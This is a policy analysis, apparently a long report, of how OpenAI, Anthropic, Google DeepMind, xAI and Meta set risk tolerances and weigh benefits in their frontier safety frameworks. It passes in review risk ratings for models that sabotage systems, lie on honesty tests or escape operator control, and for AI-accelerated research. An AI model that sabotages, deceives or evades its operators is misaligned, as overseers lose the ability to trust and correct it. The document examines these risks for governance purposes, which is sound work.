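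Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or be responsible for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict the limit to certain harms, such as single large events with no other company in the causal chain between the developer and the damage. They also accept that people will disagree about what a life is worth or how cautious to be, but companies implicitly settle those questions whenever they release a model.

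They recommend that companies define a risk tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on those thresholds. They would let a company keep a threshold that appears too loose based on its own risk estimates, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the estimates seem unreliable. Allowing for bad data is sensible, but this exception restores much of the discretion that a tolerance is meant to limit. Outsiders could check how a company uses the exception only if it published both its tolerance and each decision to depart from it.

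### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI assessment with the 18% median, later used the approach of Campos and colleagues to score twelve companies. It gave each company between 0% and 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, grouped under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere, the lowest, 8%.

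Scores for setting a risk tolerance were lower still. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The other nine companies, including Anthropic, scored below 10%.

The companies did best at describing the harm they want to prevent, for which Meta received 75%. None stated its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. On that criterion, Meta, OpenAI and Magic, a coding company, scored 10% each and the rest scored zero. Meta got its 10% for saying it hoped its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance about its risk tolerance and on justifying departures from the norms of other industries.

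These are the harms that four of the companies name, in the versions SaferAI assessed:

| Company | Harm named in its framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| Meta | A list of outcomes in words, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams |
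| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition |

Each entry gives the severity of a harm but not its probability, so a company could accept a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10 million chance of that harm without contradicting its text. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for models that might work against their operators as exploratory and declines to attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them.

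The percentages call for some caution. SaferAI both wrote the standard and applied it (the two papers share three authors), and it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with careful but unpublished methods would score badly. They also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. But their main finding on tolerance doesn't depend on how they chose or weighted the criteria, because anyone can check whether a framework contains an acceptable probability.

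A comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, seems more favourable to developers. It compares their safety frameworks with the European Union's code of practice, which includes a duty to set criteria for accepting risk. Under "Setting a Risk Tolerance", it lists Anthropic's capability thresholds as a "qualitative boundary of acceptable risks", and it treats OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's thresholds similarly. The institute found no safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

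The two assessments differ mostly over what counts as a risk tolerance. Without a risk model, a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk remains once the extra safeguards are in place. The institute describes the same gap in its own notes. It writes that OpenAI doesn't explain how it defined its thresholds, and that Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

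A company's risk tolerance, if it has one, should show up in the test it applies after adding safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives examples of that test from its members. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" the risks, but none of these phrases gives a numerical limit.

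### OpenAI's "acceptable levels"

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, comes closer to stating a risk tolerance than the company's earlier policy. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and still uses its Preparedness Framework alongside it. The new framework covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths, so OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because that framework isn't tied to the law.

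The figure of 50 deaths determines which risks the framework covers, but not how much of such a risk OpenAI will accept. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards reduce it enough. The framework doesn't give a probability for those levels. Its text would be consistent with accepting a yearly chance of 1 in 100, or of 1 in a million, of an incident that kills more than 50 people.

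The risk tiers in OpenAI's framework don't give a number for how much risk the company accepts. OpenAI calls the tiers for cyberattacks "measurable thresholds" that incorporate risk estimates, but the published descriptions are in words. For instance, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to larger attacks. The tiers for weapons and loss of control also describe abilities, and those for loss of control are mostly exploratory. OpenAI doesn't specify which combination of tier and safeguards would make the risk unacceptable. It uses a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

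Other parts of the framework are more useful to an outsider. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out, which provides a safety margin. It also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning, which is close to the seventh item in the record. OpenAI says it already estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It must compare an estimated probability with something to conclude that it is acceptable, but OpenAI doesn't disclose in the framework whether it uses a number or an unwritten sense of what is too much.

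OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes stricter procedures. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The company also reports holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A limit can evidently stop a release even when it is unstated, but outsiders can't tell from the word "sufficient" how far the model fell short.

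### xAI's numerical limits

xAI does publish numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute, its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty. The first number concerns chemical and biological weapons, the second loss of control.

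Both limits apply to behaviour in a test. Suppose an attacker can reword a question as often as he likes, and each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer. His chance of getting at least one answer is better than even after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Real attempts aren't independent, and xAI might block the account long before the 45th, so these figures are illustrative. But the limit doesn't measure how persistent attackers are, how many there are, or what they could do with an answer.

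The same limit can also allow more risk as models improve. A weak model that answers 1 in 20 restricted questions may reveal little that isn't in textbooks, while a much stronger model could meet the same limit and give far more dangerous answers. To keep the risk constant, xAI would have to lower the permitted rate as its models became more capable, and working out how fast would require a risk model that links test results to harm. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI did not tie its numbers to specific threat scenarios or safeguards.

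The honesty limit is even harder to connect with harm. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass, and nobody can infer from a pass how likely the model is to escape its operators' control. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that xAI does not define how much of that risk it would tolerate.

In Campos and colleagues' terms, xAI's limit on its answer rate resembles a threshold for safeguards, but without a stated risk tolerance for the threshold to meet. The limit is still more precise than any similar one from xAI's larger rivals, and SaferAI's researchers may have undervalued it when they reported that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse. Outsiders can check one of xAI's limits with the published MASK benchmark, but the weapons questions come from an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio.

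xAI's record also shows why the date of a limit matters. An earlier draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded thresholds in that draft, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. Without a published reason for the change, however, a reader can't rule it out.

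### Setting a limit on a risk that is hard to measure

Developers have a serious reply to this. The Frontier Model Forum explains that nuclear engineers can often estimate risks from how frequently components have failed in the past, but AI developers have no such history. Their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from experts. AI developers also face attackers who adapt, whereas aviation safety deals mainly with unintended failures.

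That is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the risk, but a much weaker reason for not stating a tolerance. A company can decide that a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a thousand deaths is too high without knowing whether a given model poses that much risk. Campos and colleagues therefore include setting the tolerance in the work a developer can finish before training the model.

Applying the limit is harder. Suppose the limit is 5 in 10,000 and experts put the risk anywhere between 1 and 100 in 10,000. The limit falls inside that range, so it doesn't determine whether the developer should release the model. The developer could require the top of the range to be below the limit. With the same hundredfold uncertainty, the bottom would then have to be below 1 in 200,000, and the developer might have to withhold a model that is quite safe. If it required only the bottom of the range to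 be below the limit, it could release this model even though the risk may be 20 times the limit.

Koessler and colleagues suggest options between those two. A company whose risk estimate is above the limit could be required to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. Such a rule needs only a rough estimate, and it would leave a record if the company knowingly went ahead with a risk above its own limit.

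Developers can put numbers on at least some risks. OpenAI reports estimating probabilities for three kinds of harm, and Anthropic has published a numerical estimate of weapons risk, which the next section examines. Such estimates may be badly wrong, but if they are good enough to inform a decision to release a model, they can also be compared with a stated limit, provided the company publishes the uncertainty.

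The Frontier Model Forum also argues that the acceptable trade-off between risks and benefits should come from public debate and "appropriate governance structures" rather than from developers alone. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators are the most legitimate body to set a limit, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through democratic processes, as they do in aviation. But companies are releasing models before any regulator has set a limit, and in doing so they are already choosing how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their own tolerance in the meantime and to consult the public when they set it. The Forum accepts that developers can be transparent about their thresholds and how they reach decisions. Publishing a provisional number, with the reasons for it, would give the public a specific limit to challenge.

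## Anthropic's published judgement that benefits justify the risks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires Risk Reports, which are meant to explain how the company weighs risk against benefit. The first is dated February 2026, and the second came out on 14 August. Anthropic hasn't published a number for the risk it will accept.

### What the policy requires

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly available model, and any model Anthropic uses only internally that could pose much greater risks of working against its operators or of automating research than the models in earlier reports.

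Anthropic uses the term *threat model* for a way its models might contribute to a catastrophe. For each one, the report gives test results, describes the safeguards and assesses the remaining absolute risk. Anthropic must also explain any changes or lapses in important safeguards since its previous report.

In one sentence, the policy requires Anthropic to explain whether it believes that benefits justify the identified risks and, if so, why. Anthropic doesn't have to measure the benefits, state how much weight it gives them, or compare releasing a model with delaying it. The policy requires a fuller analysis of benefits only if the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic defends its decision partly by pointing to competitors' models.

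Anthropic's specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. In most cases, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, receive the report and the internal criticism only after Amodei and the officer have approved the report.

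Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so if it releases one just after a report's coverage date, customers and the public may wait about seven months to learn why Anthropic thought the model's benefits justified its risks. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, but that analysis doesn't have to discuss benefits.

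Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, prevent misuse or protect someone's privacy, and the policy allows other reasons. Anthropic has to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions remove so much that an outside researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leadership or the Trust decides whether both conditions are met, and the Trust can also request a review at any time. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete text, and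 Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

Under the policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to consider whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and how the company could reduce the risks further. It doesn't specifically ask them to assess the benefits. Each year, a third party separately checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

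### The February determination

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is more than 100 pages long, and its risk-benefit determination is two sentences. The first calls the risk low for each of Anthropic's priority threat models, with a caveat about speeding up AI development elsewhere. The second concludes that Anthropic's work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it preserves the company's ability to do various things that may benefit society.

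These are the four risks and the ratings that support the conclusion:

| Risk | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model used inside a company or government tampers with systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or people lose control of it | Very low |
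| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources get hold of them | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) described Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The February ratings are in words, and the summary doesn't attach a probability to any of them. Anthropic also uses the words inconsistently, rating the risk from automated research "very low" in the table but "low" when it discusses the evidence.

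It does cite numbers for severity, including an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States. If an attack on that scale had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm would be $16 billion a year. At 1 in 100,000, it would be $160 million a year. Someone could reasonably call either chance "very low", but the benefits would have to be a hundred times larger to outweigh the first than the second.

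The probability that a novel weapon is used depends on the chances that someone tries to make it, succeeds and then uses it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that a capable group tries, a 1 in 20 chance that it succeeds with the model's help, and a 1 in 4 chance that it then uses the weapon. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 4,000 chance a year. If each estimate could be three times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 108,000. Publishing the estimates would let an intelligence analyst dispute the first and a biologist the second, which is much harder when the risk is described only as "low".

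The ratings are also hard to compare. Anthropic writes that the value at stake in automated research could be a multiple of what is at stake in the other threat models. If a catastrophe from automated research were ten times as bad as a weapons attack, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it would carry the same expected harm as a 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack. The risk with the lowest rating could then matter as much as the one with the highest. Anthropic says it has no consensus on how likely the research scenario is.

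Anthropic's treatment of sabotage shows how it could combine likelihood with severity. If sabotage by a model made a later catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from the sabotage would be about half the catastrophe's original expected harm. For example, if the original chance were 2 in 1,000, sabotage would add 1 in 1,000. A reader can follow this reasoning, but it requires a starting probability, which Anthropic's illustration doesn't include.

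### The benefits Anthropic counts

Anthropic describes three kinds of benefit, all of which depend on its models staying among the most capable. It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as life sciences and education. It can develop safety practices and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy and for legislators to require. And it can inform the public and governments about AI with more authority than an outsider could.

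Anthropic's evidence is mostly a list of things it has done, such as publishing its training methods, releasing open-source tools for auditing models, researching AI and jobs, and supporting California's SB 53. The few figures include a 70% to 75% discount for non-profits and the more than 10,000 scientists who had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days. The discount measures only price, and the number of users doesn't show how much faster they worked or what they would have used instead. The section on benefits contains no estimate of discoveries made, illnesses treated or attacks prevented.

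Anthropic deals well with the difficult question of which benefits to count. It includes only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole, so it doesn't take credit for what people do with its Claude models but could have done with a competitor's.

Anthropic weighs the benefits of being a frontier developer against the risks from its models. This compares being at the frontier with no longer being there, a choice that a developer rarely faces when it decides about a single release. Suppose that delaying one model by three months created a 5% chance that Anthropic would lose its place at the frontier. The expected loss would be 5% of the benefits of that place, plus three months' use of the model. Anthropic's determination doesn't compare those smaller losses with the risk that a delay would avoid.

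The argument could also be used to justify either a model with modest risks or a much more dangerous one, because almost any successful product helps Anthropic keep its position. It would rule out a release only if Anthropic also stated how much risk it would accept to keep that position.

Anthropic can evidently choose to delay. Soon after its stock-market flotation in November 2026, it introduced a six-week delay in developing new models, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The delay applies until January, when the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei said the decision wasn't linked to any known or suspected incident. Anthropic must have judged that it could accept losing six weeks, and a comparison of options would include its reasons for that judgement.

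Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a fuller case for staying at the frontier. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a leading company can induce others to build it more carefully. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. If he is right, Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the risk to the world.

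He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Anthropic discusses this under the heading "acceleration dynamics", noting that competitors may copy its models, infer its methods or attract more investment thanks to its success. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. But it may also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states, and it might bring powerful AI before computing hardware is plentiful enough to make it even more disruptive. Acceleration may be the largest effect of the company's existence, yet Anthropic treats it as a caveat and writes that it isn't obvious whether it does more good or harm overall.

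Amodei's claim about competitors would be easier to test than most. Anthropic could list, with dates, the practices that other companies adopted after it did, and ask those companies why they adopted them. The evidence comes largely from Anthropic, and the two people who approve the determination both work there.

Anthropic argues that a detailed account of benefits isn't yet necessary, and writes that its section on them may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. A short justification is sensible enough for a tiny risk, but this defence works only if the risks are as low as the ratings suggest.

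### The evidence behind one rating

The February rating for automated research was "very low" because Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to automate its researchers' work. The Risk Report gives five kinds of evidence for this.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public benchmark | Solved 21 of 45 on average |
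| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or close to the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, above the 0.6 below which Anthropic would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
| Trend in the performance of successive models | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

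The two internal sets of tasks no longer supported the conclusion. The first had become too easy to measure the gap between the model and a researcher, and on the second, the model had passed the threshold meant to rule out equivalence. Anthropic had low confidence in the trend, and failing half of a set of hard problems doesn't show how much a model could speed up research. The argument therefore rested mostly on the survey.

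Anthropic asked the 16 people whether, with better tools, the model had more than an even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. All 16 said no, explaining that it couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. These are informative answers from people who use the model every day. But even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from a large staff, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. Anthropic picked them to cover different roles, and they all worked for the company whose risk they were helping to rate.

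The question also covered only one of the two ways to cross the threshold. A model could double the pace of AI progress by making researchers much faster, without replacing any of them. The staff estimated productivity gains of between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. The finding may still be correct, but readers had weaker grounds for believing it than the rating suggested, and Anthropic had relied on that rating to keep the benefits section brief. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that ruling out its earlier threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

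### What changed in August

The 186-page second report covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic raised its risk rating for models that work against their operators from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased internal model called Model 2. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the analysis of models that work against their operators as formalised, and the analyses of automated research and weapons as less formalised.

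The same report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build such a weapon, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on contractors' chats with the models, which numbered about 133 million. The February report, issued before the gap was closed, had listed filters of this kind among the main protections for Anthropic's most capable models. Its rating for known weapons therefore depended partly on a safeguard that did not cover some of the traffic.

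ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for a cybersecurity audience, notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that it raised the rating for known weapons in retrospect, though not above low. The duty to look back at the previous report is the part of the policy most suited to catching such an error. It also shows why a risk estimate needs a margin for safeguards that fail unnoticed.

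According to ai.rud.is, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests. February's table rated that risk "very low", so this rating apparently rose too. A careful reader could miss the change, which is a good argument for a defined scale.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the month between the report's coverage date and its publication. He said the gap would have seemed fine a year earlier, but by August it seemed "quite a while". He reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of models' ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos Preview, an earlier model, scored 54.8%.

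In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data as part of a broader investigation. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic did so and whether any finding depended on what was removed.

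### The threshold Anthropic met in November

According to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, the Financial Times reported the day before Anthropic's flotation that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll connects this with the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator support that reading. In an early amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, filed on 10 November, it said it had met it.

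Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

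Doubling the rate here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the threshold would require 81-fold progress in one year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because that doesn't necessarily double progress.

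METR's 11-week investigation, published on 5 November, bears on all three conditions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. Because the interval includes values both below and above 2, the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic had passed the threshold of a doubling.

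Staff with access to the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, compared with roughly twice in the February survey. The two figures come from different groups and informal methods, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, nine months earlier, a rating of "very low" had rested mainly on the same kind of testimony.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the filing explains that Anthropic reached its determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic states that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system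 card assesses a single model while the determination concerns the company's future research.

The difference may affect whether outside review is required. The policy requires review when a heavily redacted report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold. On a strict reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold through its expectations without having a model that triggers a review. The policy's table of planned safeguards suggests otherwise, since it lists review by at least one disinterested outside party for this threshold, but according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere. METR published its review five days before the filing, so the review can't have been a response to it.

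Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted from its public report. If Anthropic withheld similar material from its next Risk Report, due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027, it would be hard to argue that outsiders could judge the conclusions for themselves.

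Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop development or require a new risk-benefit determination before the next report. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematically test its models' behaviour. It has dropped its earlier unconditional commitment to pause, and would now delay its models only in certain circumstances that depend on competitors.

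The timing strengthened an old objection to companies judging the benefits of their own AI. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is the company's advantage. Whether or not that is true, if faster AI research raises the company's value, its shareholders have reason to welcome a development that its Risk Report counts as a threat.

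### The reports against the seven items

The table marks the February determination, together with the analysis and policy behind it, against the seven items of a complete record.

| Item | Mark | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared | Mostly missing | Remaining a frontier developer or ceasing to be one, with no comparison of delay or restricted release |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Missing | A finding that risks are low, without a level that would be too high |
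| Risk estimate and uncertainty | Partial | Detailed evidence and some admitted doubts, summarised in undefined words |
| Benefits | Partial | Named activities, a few figures on prices and use, and no measured outcomes |
| Rule or weights | Missing | A "societal cost-benefit test" with no account of how much each side counts |
| Baseline | Partial | Benefits beyond those of the rest of the industry, and risk ratings meant to cover both marginal and industry-wide risk |
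| Who decided, dissent and reversal | Partial | The two people who decide, but no internal objection to the determination and no condition that would reverse it |

The August report improves the third mark somewhat, because in it Anthropic corrects an earlier rating and admits the failure that made the correction necessary. The report also makes the lack of a decision rule more important. Anthropic raised at least two of its four ratings in six months, but the February determination doesn't specify a rating at which the benefits would no longer be enough, so a reader can't tell whether the increases brought the company any closer to a different decision.

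## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers treat benefits

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all write in their safety frameworks that AI will do a great deal of good. Unlike Anthropic, none of them commits to publishing a conclusion on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Judging their frameworks on the fourth and fifth items of a complete record means checking whether their rules for release take benefits into account. OpenAI leaves benefits out of its release test. Google DeepMind allows them to be considered in two places. Meta promised in 2025 to consider them, then dropped the promise in 2026.

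### OpenAI's test of risk alone

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. High capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities open new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before it deploys a model with a High capability. A model with a Critical capability needs such safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. Neither rule has an exception for models with large benefits.

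OpenAI staff write two reports on each model that might cross a threshold. One covers the model's capabilities, and the other lists the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work against each, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads both. It considers the model's capability, the harm that might follow, how well the safeguards work, and the risk other companies' models already pose, but its criteria don't include benefits. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or reject the safeguards and propose better ones.

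OpenAI presents benefits as the reason for having safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the post that introduced the 2025 version of its framework, the company says it expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from the same capabilities it tracks as dangerous, and describes early work on safeguards as the way to "safely unlock" those benefits. In the framework's list of changes, OpenAI adds that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

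A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some virologists, and a delay deprives every user of some benefit. OpenAI has no step for recording these losses. The closest it comes is asking its advisory group to keep recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which affects the choice of safeguards but not the decision about how much risk is too much.

A test of risk alone also gives a developer no way to choose between two options that both pass. In the earlier worked example, broad release carried a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and restricted release a 1 in 20,000 chance. Both would pass under a limit of 1 in 500, even though restricted release was better by $6.3 billion a year if a catastrophe would kill 1 million people and the weight was 1.

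The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and is responsible for "accepting any residual risks". This person can reject the advisory group's recommendation or decide without it. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI lists what the advisory group considers but not what the chief executive considers. If the chief executive released a model after the group found its safeguards insufficient, it might be because the chief executive thought the group had misjudged the safeguards, or thought the product was worth the risk. OpenAI's rule allows only the first reason, but an outsider would have trouble telling which one applied.

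OpenAI promises to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision" for major releases, subject to redactions for safety or intellectual property. If a benefit decided the outcome, an honest account would have to mention it, even though the rule does not include benefits as a factor.

The word "sufficiently" also allows benefits to influence the decision. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, a critic welcomes the clearer structure but objects that OpenAI mostly fails to state a "level of assurance" for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two executives could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient because one expected the model to speed up cancer research, and neither would have to mention cancer research in the written decision.

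In the 2025 text of its framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. The 2025 text doesn't specify which safeguards would be enough for such a model, so readers can't use it to check a decision to continue.

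OpenAI has since described using safety cases. The writer of a safety case breaks a claim, such as "the chance that this model escapes its test environment and causes severe harm is acceptably low", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. This should make the risk assessment much easier to check than a list of safeguards. If a developer had to make the case before continuing a training run, it would also have to do its reasoning before it had a finished product to sell. But a safety case takes the acceptable level of risk as given. If OpenAI set that level with the expected benefits in mind, those benefits would not appear in the argument.

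### Google DeepMind's two openings for benefits

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a main rule similar to OpenAI's. When a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, Google DeepMind releases it only if safeguards have brought the residual risk to "an acceptable level". The considerations listed for this judgement include how well the safeguards work, how widely the company plans to deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often related harms have occurred, but not the model's benefits.

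Google DeepMind considers benefits in a note on deciding whether a safeguard has reduced the risk enough. The company calls proportionality central to this decision and wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". For example, a stricter filter might stop one more harmful request in every hundred but also turn away one biologist in ten. The note seems to allow the company to do without such a filter and call the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't specify how many biologists the company should be willing to turn away to block one attacker.

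The other provision that allows benefits to count is more explicit. It concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run it. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against theft of these weights for each capability threshold, but will accept less security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

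The exception makes sense, since guarding something against theft is pointless if the owner plans to give it away. It is also the only rule in the three companies' current release tests that weighs benefits against risks. But Google DeepMind doesn't explain which benefits it would count, how it would estimate them or how far they would have to outweigh the risks.

The exception for open release also covers the most dangerous capabilities. One threshold covers a model that could do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind recommends "exceptional security" for this model. To release it openly under the exception, the company would still have to find the residual risk acceptable. That would be difficult, because it recognises that people who obtain a model's parameters may be able to remove its safeguards. Nothing suggests that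 Google DeepMind plans such a release, but a rule meant for extreme cases should make clear whether it would allow one.

Benefits also influenced Google DeepMind's security levels, which use a scale based on the work of RAND, a US research institute. A higher number means stronger protection. The company mentions innovation when it explains its choice of level for four of its five main thresholds.

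| What the model can do | Recommended level | How the cost to innovation counts |
|---|---|---|
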